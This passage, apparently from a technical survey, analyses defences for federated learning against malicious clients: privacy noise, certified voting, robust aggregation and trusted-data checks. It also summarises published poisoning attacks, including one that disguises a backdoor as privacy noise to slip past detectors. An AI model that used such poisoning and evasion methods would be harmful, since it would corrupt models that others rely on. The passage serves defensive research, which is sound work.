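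Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, have the server prove that it correctly filtered the updates and averaged the rest. But the server sees every update unencrypted. They left hiding the updates out of scope because sorting, comparing and selecting hidden data takes a lot of computation.

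## Adding noise and voting among separate models

Adding noise and voting can both guarantee something about what the finished model will do, whereas a norm bound only limits how far malicious clients can move the model in one round. The server can add random noise during training, which limits how much a few clients can change the probability of any result. Alternatively, it can train separate models on separate groups of clients and have the models vote, so that a few clients can change only a few votes. Both guarantees hold whatever the malicious clients send, provided there are few enough of them and the server is honest.

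### Noise added by the server

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, analysed the standard method. The server clips each update to a maximum length $T$, adds up the clipped updates $\bar\Delta_k$, adds noise $Z$ to the sum and divides by the number of clients $n$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k\in S_t}\bar\Delta_k + Z\right).$$

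Each entry of $Z$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma T$. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise on each parameter is typically as large as the biggest change one client could make to it. The amount of noise stays the same as the cohort grows, but the honest clients' combined update gets larger, so larger systems lose less accuracy.

The server clips the updates and adds noise after they arrive, so the guarantee covers any update, including one an attacker designed after studying the current model. The privacy loss adds up from round to round, and the $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee is the total for the whole training run.

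### From one malicious client to many

Let $p_0$ be the probability that training without any malicious clients produces a model with a certain backdoor, and let $p_j$ be the probability when $j$ malicious clients take part. By the definition of differential privacy, adding one more client gives $p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta$. Adding a second gives

$$p_2 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_1 + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}p_0 + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

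After $k$ such steps,

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

This result, known as group privacy, weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one client can multiply the probability by at most 2.7, but ten clients can multiply it by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The $\delta$ term also grows, so a $\delta$ of 0.00001 for one client becomes 0.13 for ten.

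Suppose again that the backdoor would appear 1% of the time without an attacker, and ignore $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 20% for three malicious clients and 55% for four. For five it exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit stays below 50% for up to 39 malicious clients.

These figures compare training with the malicious clients to training without them. If an attacker instead compromises clients that were honest, each one counts twice, because this removes an honest participant and adds a malicious one.

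The same reasoning shows when a model's answer is safe. Take one input, and let $F_y$ and $F_z$ be the model's confidence in the leading label and the runner-up, averaged over the randomness in training. Ignoring $\delta$ again, $k$ malicious clients can at worst divide $F_y$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_z$ by the same factor. The leading label therefore stays ahead if

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_y}{F_z}.$$

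If the two averages are 0.90 and 0.05, the answer is safe from one malicious client when $\varepsilon = 1$ and from 14 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An operator would have to train the model many times to estimate these averages.

More noise lowers $\varepsilon$ but also makes the model less accurate, which narrows the gap between $F_y$ and $F_z$. Xie and colleagues found that moderate noise therefore protected answers better than heavy noise. They also found that the defense tolerated fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

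### Noise added by clients

If each of 1,000 clients adds enough noise to hide its whole update, the total noise is $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32, times what an honest server would add. The clients can avoid this by splitting the server's amount of noise among themselves, but then the total is large enough only if they all add their shares.

Many systems protect only single examples rather than whole clients. During local training, each client limits the influence of every example and adds noise to the result. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular photo or message was in the training data.

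Example-level noise added by clients protects against only a few poisoned examples. This may help a hospital that trains honestly but has a handful of bad records. A malicious client with 500 poisoned examples counts as a group of 500, for which the factor $e^{500\varepsilon}$ is too large to be useful. An attacker who controls the client's software can also skip the clipping and the noise. This noise therefore gives no guarantee against a malicious client, although it may still weaken some attacks in practice.

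### What early tests found

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* compared adding noise on the clients with adding it on the server. In the main test, 2,400 clients trained a digit classifier, with 24 in each cohort. One attacker in every round taught the model to read any digit with a white pixel in the bottom right corner as 0. Equal values of $\varepsilon$ do not mean equal protection, because the server-side noise protected whole clients and the client-side noise protected single examples.

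| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Norm bound of 5 and light noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Client noise, $\varepsilon = 7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Client noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Server noise, $\varepsilon = 8$ | 38% | 83% |
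| Server noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 6% | 78% |

The paper concludes that noise works better than a norm bound, but its summary compares noise with the looser bound of 5. The bound of 3 stopped the backdoor almost as well as server noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ and kept about 12 points more accuracy. On this task, an operator unconcerned with privacy had little reason to add noise. The case for noise was stronger on photographs. The backdoor worked 26% of the time with a norm bound of 10 and 8% of the time with server noise at $\varepsilon = 2.8$, though accuracy fell from 84% to 78%.

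The measured protection was also much stronger than the guarantee implies. At $\varepsilon = 3$, the guarantee still allows a single client to multiply the odds of a backdoor by 20. The privacy calculation assumes that the server draws clients at random, but the test placed an attacker in every round.

In a second set of tests, all 100 clients took part in every round. When 30 of them were malicious, noise added by the clients reduced the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 35% if the attackers added it too. If the attackers left it out, the backdoor worked better than with no defence, because the noise weakened only the honest updates.

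### Newer attacks on noisy training

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extends this finding to untargeted poisoning. It tested three systems in which clients add noise or randomise their parameters. Two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to stop training. On handwritten digits, the error rate of a system with example-level noise rose from 5% to 89%, about the same as guessing. Attackers who added the noise as instructed did just as much damage as those who left it out, if they knew how many clients were honest.

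These tests used plain averaging. With Multi-Krum, attackers who could also read the honest clients' uploads had to control about 15% of clients to push the error rate above 60% in the two systems that add noise during local training.

Stronger privacy made those two systems more vulnerable. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, 5–10% of clients could severely damage them even when the server used Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. A smaller $\varepsilon$ tightens the limit on what malicious clients can do when an honest server adds the noise, but when clients add it, a smaller $\varepsilon$ mainly obscures what the honest ones have learned. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed run is also hard to repeat, because the clients have already used up their privacy budgets.

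Adding noise to individual updates also weakens norm bounds. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of a million parameters has an L2 norm of about 10. The server has to set a bound that allows for this noise, or it will clip every honest client's update. An attacker who adds no noise can then use the whole allowance for poisoning the model.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) showed that malicious clients can use privacy noise to hide a backdoor. They coordinate their updates so that each one looks like an honest client's noisy update, but the backdoor remains when the server combines them. The attack requires at least two malicious clients in the same round and full control of their software, but no knowledge of the server's defence.

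The tests had 120 clients with 30 in each cohort, six of them malicious. Across four image and text tasks and six detectors, including Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, the disguised backdoor worked 90% of the time on average, compared with 58% when the attackers added ordinary noise and 52% when they added none. Noise alone was a weak defence against this many attackers, even without the disguise. On handwritten digits with no detector, attackers who added ordinary noise succeeded 97% of the time at $\varepsilon = 5$ and 77% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

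The noise did not always hide the attack. On a task with tweets, the backdoor succeeded 25% of the time against FLAME when a round had two malicious clients, compared with 95% when it had four. At $\varepsilon = 10$ there was too little noise to hide the malicious updates, and Krum, FLAME and FreqFed each kept the backdoor's success rate on digits below 15%.

The result applies to example-level noise added by clients. When an honest server adds all the noise, clients send no noise for an attacker to imitate, so the attack does not undermine the group privacy guarantee. Li and colleagues did not test client-added noise that protects whole clients. When they added server noise on top of the clients' own, the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 42%, but accuracy fell from 88% to 11%.

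### How voting limits an attacker

The second method needs no noise. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assigns each client to one of $N$ groups by putting its user ID through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way. Each group trains its own model by any federated method. All $N$ models then vote on how to classify an input, and the label with the most votes is chosen.

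Suppose that without an attack $n_y$ models vote for the winning label $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$. Each malicious client belongs to only one group, so $m$ of them can corrupt at most $m$ models. In the worst case, every corrupted model switches its vote from $y$ to $z$. That leaves at least $n_y - m$ votes for $y$ and at most $n_z + m$ for $z$, so $y$ still wins if

$$n_y - m > n_z + m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < \frac{n_y-n_z}{2}.$$

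If 500 models vote 400 to 100, 149 malicious clients cannot change the result, because they can only narrow the vote to 251 to 249. With 150, they could force a tie. FLCert breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so the limit rises to 150 when the winning label has the lower number.

The proof requires an uncorrupted group to produce the same model with or without the attack, so each group trains with a fixed random seed. The server doesn't need to know which groups are corrupt or how the attack works. The proof also applies to a vote that may already include corrupt groups. If an operator sees a vote of 400 to 100 after training, removing the influence of any 149 clients would not have changed the result.

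The limit depends on the number of groups, not the number of clients. In a population of a million, 149 clients are 0.015%, which just covers Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling of 0.01% for altered updates but not their ceiling of 0.1% for tampered data.

Even a unanimous vote tolerates no more than half as many malicious clients as there are groups. If each group has $g$ clients, the largest share of malicious clients that voting can withstand is therefore about

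$$\frac{1}{2g}.$$

If 10% of clients are malicious, withstanding them requires groups of at most five clients, which means training 200,000 models for a population of a million. Withstanding 0.01% allows groups of 5,000, which reduces the number of models to 200. If ten hospitals formed five pairs, a unanimous vote would withstand two malicious hospitals, but each model would learn from only two hospitals' data.

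### Accuracy and cost

Both papers on voting measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the models classify correctly with a large enough margin to withstand $m$ malicious clients. Accuracy on the test set cannot fall below this figure, whatever those $m$ clients do.

In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) introduced the method with overlapping groups. They drew 500 random groups of ten from 1,000 clients, so each client helped to train five models on average. Certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 88% with 20 malicious clients and reached zero with 61.

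Random groups change the calculation, because one malicious client can affect several models. Among all possible groups of $k$ clients out of $n$, the share that contains at least one of $m$ malicious clients is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The share of possible groups that include a malicious client is about 18% with 20 malicious clients and 47% with 61. The winner's lead, as a share of all the votes, must be more than twice that. The server also has to allow for sampling error because it trains only 500 of the possible groups. With this allowance, even a unanimous vote is not enough once there are 61 malicious clients.

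FLCert's separate groups withstood more attackers. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, its certified accuracy on digits was 81% against 100 malicious clients when the data were evenly distributed, and about 74% when they were not. But each group had only about two clients, so the individual models were less accurate, and a single shared model did better when there was no attack.

Cao and colleagues also compared FLCert with CRFL, a noise-based defence from 2021. CRFL clips the parameters of the combined model and adds noise to them, then classifies each input by a vote among noisy copies of the finished model. The comparison used a clipping limit of 15, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 1,000 copies. CRFL was more accurate than FLCert when there were no malicious clients, but Cao and colleagues reported that its certified accuracy was zero with one malicious client.

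That zero reflects the limits of CRFL's guarantee, not a test in which a single client broke CRFL. The guarantee covers a particular backdoor attack, in which the malicious clients make limited changes to their data and enlarge their updates in a single round. It does not extend to arbitrary attacks, because a malicious client can change its data without limit.

Training 500 models need not give clients more work than training one. In FLCert, each client helps train only one group's model, and small groups finish training sooner. In the digit test, a group's model needed fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single shared model. When Cao and colleagues gave clients the same workload as in ordinary training, FLCert's certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 73%, one percentage point below its best.

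The drawback is that every prediction after training requires running all 500 models. If a keyboard model takes up 5 MB, a phone would need 2.5 GB to store the full set. Cao and colleagues suggest compressing the models and running them in parallel.

Small groups also weaken secure aggregation, because a server that controls one client in a group of two can work out the other's update. Voting can override what models learn from people with unusual data. If only 20 phones use a certain dialect, their data can influence at most 20 of the 500 models, and the other 480 will outvote those models.

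### How large an attacker the guarantees cover

The server-noise figures below assume that the backdoor would appear 1% of the time without an attack. They leave out $\delta$, and a backdoor counts as covered if its probability stays below 50%. The voting figures apply to one input at a time.

| Method | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|
| Server noise protecting whole clients, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 1 |
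| Server noise protecting whole clients, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 3 |
| Server noise protecting whole clients, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 39 |
| Client noise protecting single examples | None |
| 500 random groups of ten from 1,000 clients, unanimous vote | 60 |
| 500 separate groups, vote of 400 to 100 | 149 |
| 500 separate groups, unanimous vote | 249 |

None of these methods protects against an attacker who enrols thousands of fake clients, so they depend on admission controls. PoisonedFL's success against FLCert is consistent with FLCert's proof, which does not apply once the number of malicious clients exceeds the margin.

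An answer without a certificate may still withstand an attack. The calculation for voting assumes that every corrupted model switches to the runner-up, which a real attack may not achieve. Cao and colleagues proved that no better limit is possible without assumptions about how each group trains, but a particular training method may tolerate more malicious clients. Norm bounds and medians may also protect many answers, though nobody has proved a limit of this kind for those methods.

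A good test result, unlike a certificate, doesn't guarantee that a defense will stop other attacks. In the 2022 tests, client noise limited one attacker in a cohort of 24 to a 10% success rate, but four years later six attackers in a cohort of 30 got past similar noise almost every time. A certificate would have ruled out such a failure for any attacker within its limit. But it guarantees only that malicious clients have not changed the answer, which may still be wrong for other reasons.

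## Replacing the average with medians, votes or a trusted reference

A defence can also change how the server combines the updates. A median or a vote limits each client's influence without a fixed cap on each update, as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If half or more are malicious, the server needs information that the updates don't contain, such as a small dataset it trusts.

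### Medians, trimmed means and votes

The median described earlier is called coordinate-wise because the server takes it separately for each parameter. For the first cohort's values of −54, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the median was 1.0. Three other rules treat the same values as follows.

- The trimmed mean drops the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With $c=1$ it drops −54 and 1.1, which leaves a mean of 0.97.
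- The geometric median treats each update as a single point and finds the point $v$ with the smallest total distance to all of them, $\sum_k \|v-\Delta_k\|$. With one parameter it equals the ordinary median.
- In a majority vote on signs, each client sends only a plus or a minus for each parameter. The server moves the parameter a fixed step in the direction with more votes, here upwards by four votes to one.

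In Federated Rank Learning (FRL), clients send rankings instead of updates. The network's parameters keep their random starting values, and training only decides which connections to keep. Each client ranks the connections by usefulness, and the server adds up the ranks and keeps the connections with the highest totals. Suppose four honest clients give 3 points to connection A, 2 to B and 1 to C, and one attacker reverses the order. The totals are 13, 10 and 7, so a server that keeps two connections keeps A and B. The attacker cannot give C more than 3 points. With three attackers and two honest clients, the totals are 9, 10 and 11, and the server drops A.

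Like the median, the other rules are borderline cases of anomaly detection, because they reduce the influence of extreme values without flagging any client. They can also reduce the influence of honest clients with rare data. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) because each has learned something different. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model doesn't change. The mean and the geometric median are both (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

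In a sign vote, a majority of clients with small updates can also override a minority with much larger ones. If six clients' updates would raise a parameter by 0.01 and four would lower it by 1, the parameter rises.

Some of these rules are easier to combine with secure aggregation than others. Medians and trimmed means require the server to sort individual values, which secure aggregation hides. Sign and ranking votes need only totals, so secure aggregation can supply them if each client proves that its vote is valid. Without that proof, a client could send 1,000 instead of +1. A server can approximate the geometric median by repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives more weight to clients closer to the current estimate. Secure aggregation can supply the sums for these averages too, but clients would have to prove that they had computed their own weights correctly.

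### How far attackers can move the median

Suppose the honest clients' values for one parameter follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share $m$ of all clients is malicious and sends huge positive numbers. The median of all the values is then the honest value that has a share $\frac{1}{2(1-m)}$ of the other honest values below it. In terms of $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve, the attackers shift the median by

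$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-m)}\right).$$

With 30% malicious clients, the median falls at the 71st percentile of the honest values, 0.57 standard deviations above their mean. The table compares the median with a trimmed mean that drops as many values from each end as there are attackers, and with an average that limits every value to between -2 and 2.

| Malicious clients | Median | Trimmed mean | Average with a cap of 2 |
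|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.09 | 0.80 |

For a single parameter, the median is thus hardly better than a well-chosen cap. Its advantage is larger when an attacker concentrates on a few parameters of a large model. If the model has a million parameters and each honest value has a standard deviation of 1, a typical honest update has a length of about 1,000, so the norm bound has to be at least that large. Attackers who make up 10% of clients can then put the full length of their updates into one parameter and shift its average by 100, while the coordinate-wise median limits the shift to 0.14.

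Even a small shift can reverse an update when honest clients disagree. Suppose the honest mean is 0.5 standard deviations above zero, so the parameter should rise. If 30% of clients push it down, the median drops to −0.07 standard deviations and the parameter falls instead. Attackers can also repeat the shift in every round, which is how PoisonedFL defeated the median and the trimmed mean with 17% of clients malicious.

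The median is less precise than the mean even without an attack. For values on a bell curve, it varies about 25% more from one cohort to the next, so a server would need about 57% more clients to get the same precision.

### The limits below one half

A rule's breakdown point is the share of malicious clients at which it can no longer guarantee anything. For the median this is one half, and the formula above grows without limit as $m$ approaches 50%. A trimmed mean fails at a smaller share if the operator trims too little, because it drops only $c$ values from each end and the attackers may have more than $c$ clients.

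These limits assume that honest clients broadly agree. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that no rule can do as well when honest clients' data differ. In a small example, ten clients each prefer some value for one parameter, and the best value is the average of what the honest ones prefer. Client 1 reports 10 and the other nine report 0. The honest average is 10/9 (about 1.1) if client 10 is the attacker, and 0 if client 1 is. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so whatever value it picks is off by at least 5/9 (about 0.56) in one of them.

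The error is larger when four of the ten clients may be malicious. Clients 1 to 4 report 10 and the rest report 0. The honest average is 6.7 if clients 7 to 10 are malicious and 0 if clients 1 to 4 are. Any estimate is off by at least 3.3 in one of the two cases, although 60% of clients are honest in both.

The theorem covers whole models. A client's gradient, $\nabla\mathcal L_i$, is the direction in which its error rises fastest, so one step of honest training moves the model the opposite way. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of honest clients and $\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}$ their average gradient. Allouah and colleagues measure the differences between honest clients with two numbers, $G$ and $B$, such that for every model

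$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\|\nabla\mathcal L_i-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\|^2 \le G^2+B^2\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}\|^2 .$$

$G$ covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ covers disagreement that grows as the model gets further from the best one. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, an algorithm can guarantee an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible only if

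$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. The theorem is for simple bowl-shaped error functions, but a similar bound holds for the more complicated ones of neural networks.

The breakdown point is one half if $B=0$ and a quarter if $B^2=2$. Even when the share of malicious clients is below the breakdown point, more training cannot bring the error under the second limit. With $B=0$, that limit is 16 times as high when 40% of clients are malicious as when 10% are.

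Allouah and colleagues found a similar drop in an experiment on handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and up to nine attackers sent their updates with the signs reversed. The researchers tested the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, and strengthened each by first averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

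*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument to derive a lower bound for training on random samples of data. It constructs two problems that have different best models but give the same result under a robust rule, so any training method that uses this result must be wrong on at least one of them.

Allouah and colleagues also show that the trimmed mean's worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of attackers, so an operator who expects few attackers may prefer it to the median. The median's worst-case error does not shrink this way, because the median can differ from the honest mean even without an attack, as in the example with (1, 0, 0).

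### Two newer rules

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed a weighted average that doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. The server starts with the plain average and the typical distance of the updates from it. It then estimates the probability $\pi_k$ that each client is honest, which is lower for updates further away, and computes a new average:

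$$\bar w=\frac{\sum_k\pi_k w_k}{\sum_k\pi_k} .$$

It repeats both steps until the average settles. The tests used 20 clients with unevenly distributed data. In one attack, malicious clients reversed their updates and made them four times as long, and in the other they planted a backdoor. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs.

| Rule | Accuracy under reversed updates, 20% / 40% malicious | Backdoor success, 20% / 40% malicious |
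|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10% / 10% | 99% / 100% |
| Median | 85% / 64% | 47% / 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 84% / 64% | 98% / 100% |
| Geometric median | 86% / 78% | 15% / 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 90% / 88% | 8% / 8% |
| Bayesian average | 89% / 88% | 8% / 8% |

The three classical rules became much less effective well before half the clients were malicious, especially against backdoors. The Bayesian average matched Multi-Krum, even though Multi-Krum was set to the correct number of attackers. But the attacks were standard ones, and none targeted the Bayesian rule. The two rules that did best are also the closest to anomaly detection. The Bayesian rule estimates each client's probability of being honest from its distance to the others, which amounts to giving it an outlier score and carries the same risk for honest clients whose data are unusual.

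Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, kept the median and the trimmed mean but changed the updates that go into them. In their system, FoundationFL, the server records the highest and lowest value of each parameter, which gives two extreme updates. It finds the client update that is furthest from both, measured by its distance to the nearer one, and adds copies of it to the set. With 100 clients it adds 50 copies, then takes the median or trimmed mean of all 150 updates. (The paper says at one point that a high score suggests a malicious client, but the algorithm copies the update with the highest score.)

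With 20% malicious clients, an attack designed to defeat the median and trimmed mean raised the median's error rate on handwritten digits from 5% to 23%, but with FoundationFL the median's error stayed at 5%. On shopping records (Purchase), the same attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 21% to 47% without FoundationFL and from 17% to 21% with it. FoundationFL reduced error under most of the attacks tested.

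The method depends heavily on which update the server copies. If 25 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server adds 50 copies of one of their updates, 75 of the 150 updates are malicious, which is enough to break the median. Fang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the rule and every client's update. Such an attacker could work out which update the server will copy without seeing the copies, which the paper argues are hidden because the server is secure. Their convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that the added updates come from a clean dataset, which FoundationFL doesn't have. In the instruction-tuning tests described earlier, FoundationFL did little to stop a backdoor even when fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data.

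### Why more than half is different

The earlier cohort with three malicious clients showed that the server can receive the same updates whichever group is honest, so any rule that depends only on the updates gives the same answer in both cases. A rule that picks one of the two groups at random is right only half the time. Comparing updates over many rounds doesn't help if the attackers keep behaving like honest clients with different data.

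With six clients on one side and four on the other, the server could choose the larger group, but only if most clients were guaranteed to be honest. If the only guarantee is that at least 20% are honest, there could be five equally large groups, any of which might be the honest one. To choose between them, the server needs outside information. FLAB, for example, relied on a known sign of one kind of attack. The more general options are data the server can trust or the judgement of clients who know that they are honest.

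### A small trusted dataset

FLTrust's reference is the update $g_0$ that the server computes in each round from its small trusted dataset. The trust score of client $i$ is the cosine of the angle between its update $g_i$ and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

$$s_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right).$$

The server scales every update to the length of its own and takes an average weighted by trust score:

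$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j s_j}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i .$$

Suppose the reference is (1, 0). A client that sends (2, 0) gets a score of 1, one that sends (3, 4) gets 0.6, and an attacker who sends (−10, 0) gets 0. The combined update is (0.85, 0.30), and a thousand copies of that attacker would not change it.

More careful attackers can still outweigh the honest clients if there are enough of them. Suppose ten honest clients send (1, 0) and 90 malicious ones send (0.5, 0.87), which points partly in the same direction. Each attacker scores only 0.5, but their scores total 45, against ten for the honest clients. The combined update is about (0.59, 0.71), so it moves the model further in the attackers' direction than in the honest one. FLTrust has no fixed breakdown point at one half, but a malicious majority can still defeat it, and the PoisonedFL attack did so with a minority.

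Zeno++ also uses trusted data, but scores each update by how much it would reduce the model's error on that data. The server accepts the update if the score passes a preset threshold.

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) do without the threshold in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*. The server uses trusted data to calculate each client model's loss, a numerical measure of its error. It then splits the models into low-loss and high-loss groups and averages only the low-loss group. The researchers state that the method works with a trusted server and just one honest client.

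The argument is simplest if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. Let $f_S(x)$ be the loss of model $x$ on the server's data and $f(x)$ its true loss, and suppose that the two never differ by more than $\delta$. If an honest client submits $x_h$ and the server picks $x^*$, then

$$f(x^*)\le f_S(x^*)+\delta\le f_S(x_h)+\delta\le f(x_h)+2\delta .$$

The chosen model is therefore almost as good as the honest one, however many malicious models there are. But this argument doesn't cover the method that Kritharakis and colleagues tested, which averages a whole group of models that may include malicious ones with fairly low losses.

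They tested it with ten clients, five of them malicious. When the attackers mislabelled their training data, the new method was 98% accurate on handwritten digits, compared with 50% for Multi-Krum and 41% for the median. On colour photographs, both the new method and Multi-Krum were 65% accurate under the same attack. These tests don't show what happens with only one honest client in ten. The data were also evenly distributed, and the server held about 4,000 to 5,000 trusted images, nearly as many as each client.

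The tests also didn't include backdoors. A model with a backdoor can have a low loss on clean data, so it could pass this check. FLTrust has a similar weakness, because an update can point mostly in the reference's direction and still carry a hidden change.

### What a biased reference does

The server's dataset also determines which honest clients can influence the model. If the server has no examples of a dialect, its reference update might be (1, 0), while an honest client trained only on that dialect might send (0, 5). FLTrust would give this client a score of zero, the same as the attacker's. A malicious client that sends (1, 1), with a backdoor in the second parameter, would score 0.71.

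Including minority examples in the server's dataset doesn't solve the problem if there are too few. Suppose a new model makes mistakes on 12% of majority inputs instead of 10%, but on 20% of minority inputs instead of 40%. If minority speakers make up 20% of users, the overall error rate falls from 16% to 13.6%. If they make up only 5% of the server's dataset, the measured error rate rises from 11.5% to 12.4%. A server that judges models by loss would then keep the old model, even though the new one makes fewer errors across its users.

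Splitting clients by loss makes this worse, because it produces a high-loss group even without an attack. This did little harm with evenly distributed data, where Kritharakis and colleagues measured 67.0% accuracy on photographs without attackers, against 67.3% for plain averaging. They left uneven data for later work, and there the excluded clients could be the same minority in every round.

An operator can reduce the bias by paying volunteers from each group of users for examples and measuring the loss separately for each group. But even small groups then need enough examples for a reliable measurement. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also object in *MUDGUARD* that collecting such data defeats the purpose of federated learning. This objection is too broad, because volunteers can agree to share data that other users keep private. It is stronger for hospitals, whose rare cases may be the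 hardest to share.

Trusted-data checks can work with secure aggregation if clients take on the overhead of EIFFeL's proofs. Wang and colleagues tested EIFFeL with FLTrust and Zeno++.

### Keeping several models

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) needs no trusted dataset because it keeps a list of models, at least one of which should be good. The idea comes from list decoding, a way of handling messages with so many errors that more than one original is possible. Each round has five steps.

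1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random.
2. The client trains the model and returns an update. A malicious client can return anything.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has one model too many.
4. Every client receives the whole list and votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own data.
5. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

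If at least a share $\gamma$ of clients is honest, the list must hold at least $\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$ models ($1/\gamma$ rounded down). With 40% honest clients, the list needs two models and holds three during the vote. The model in last place can have at most a third of the votes, so a model that all the honest clients support survives even if every attacker votes against it. With 20% honest clients, the list needs five models.

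Progress slows as the list grows. A round is sure to help only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client. The chance of this is at least $\gamma/q$, where $\gamma$ is the share of honest clients and $q$ is the number of models on the list. This lower bound is 20% when 40% of clients are honest, and 4% when 20% are. Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the best model on the list still approaches the optimum to within a remaining error. Their proof requires bowl-shaped error functions, clients with similar data and a known minimum share of honest clients.

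In the tests, 35 clients, 60% of them malicious, trained on similar sets of handwritten characters. The table shows a neural network's lowest accuracy across six attacks.

| Method | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 1% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric median | 1% |
| Norm bound | 0% |
| LiD-FL | 71% |

The norm bound beat LiD-FL when malicious clients sent random noise, reaching 78% accuracy. LiD-FL's worst result fell to 60% when the attackers voted at random among the poorer models instead of always choosing the worst one. LiD-FL's accuracies are for the best model on its final list, so clients have to test the models and identify the best one to get that result.

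The vote is vulnerable if honest clients disagree. Suppose there are 35 clients, 14 of them honest, and three models on the ballot. A model that all 14 honest clients support is safe. If three of those clients prefer another model because their data are unusual, the first model gets only 11 votes. The 21 attackers can then split their votes so that the other two models get 12 each, and the server deletes the first model, which has the fewest votes, even though most honest clients chose it. A longer ballot tolerates more disagreement among honest clients but slows training further.

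The guarantee also covers only loss, so honest clients may vote for a model with a backdoor if it does well on their own data. The six attacks did not include backdoors. In its basic form, LiD-FL cannot use secure aggregation, because each new model comes from a single client, whose update the server sees in full.

### MUDGUARD's claim

Wang and colleagues designed MUDGUARD for a malicious majority of clients and a malicious minority of servers. It needs at least three servers but no trusted dataset. The clients split their updates into shares so that a minority of servers cannot read them. The servers jointly compare the updates and sort them into clusters, then average each cluster separately and send each client only its own cluster's model.

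This is consistent with the symmetry argument because the servers never decide which cluster is honest. An honest client trusts its cluster's model because its own update belongs to that cluster. The arrangement suits hospitals that will each use the model they helped train. A keyboard maker would still have to choose which of several models to send to a billion phones, most of which didn't take part in the last round.

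To reduce the cryptographic work, each client submits only the sign of each parameter's change. Two updates are similar if most of their signs match. The servers describe each client by its similarity to every other client and cluster clients whose descriptions are close. Each client also publishes a special hash (a short fingerprint) of its update. A cluster's hashes can be combined into the hash of the summed updates, which lets clients check that the servers added up the right updates.

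In tests on handwritten digits with 100 clients, Wang and colleagues compared the honest group's model with one trained by the same number of honest clients without an attack. Accuracy was 95–98% with 60% malicious clients, against 98% without an attack, and 94–97% with 90% malicious clients, against 97%. The abstract gives a backdoor success rate of about 0–5%, but the detailed results reach 9% for a backdoor on rare inputs with 90% malicious clients.

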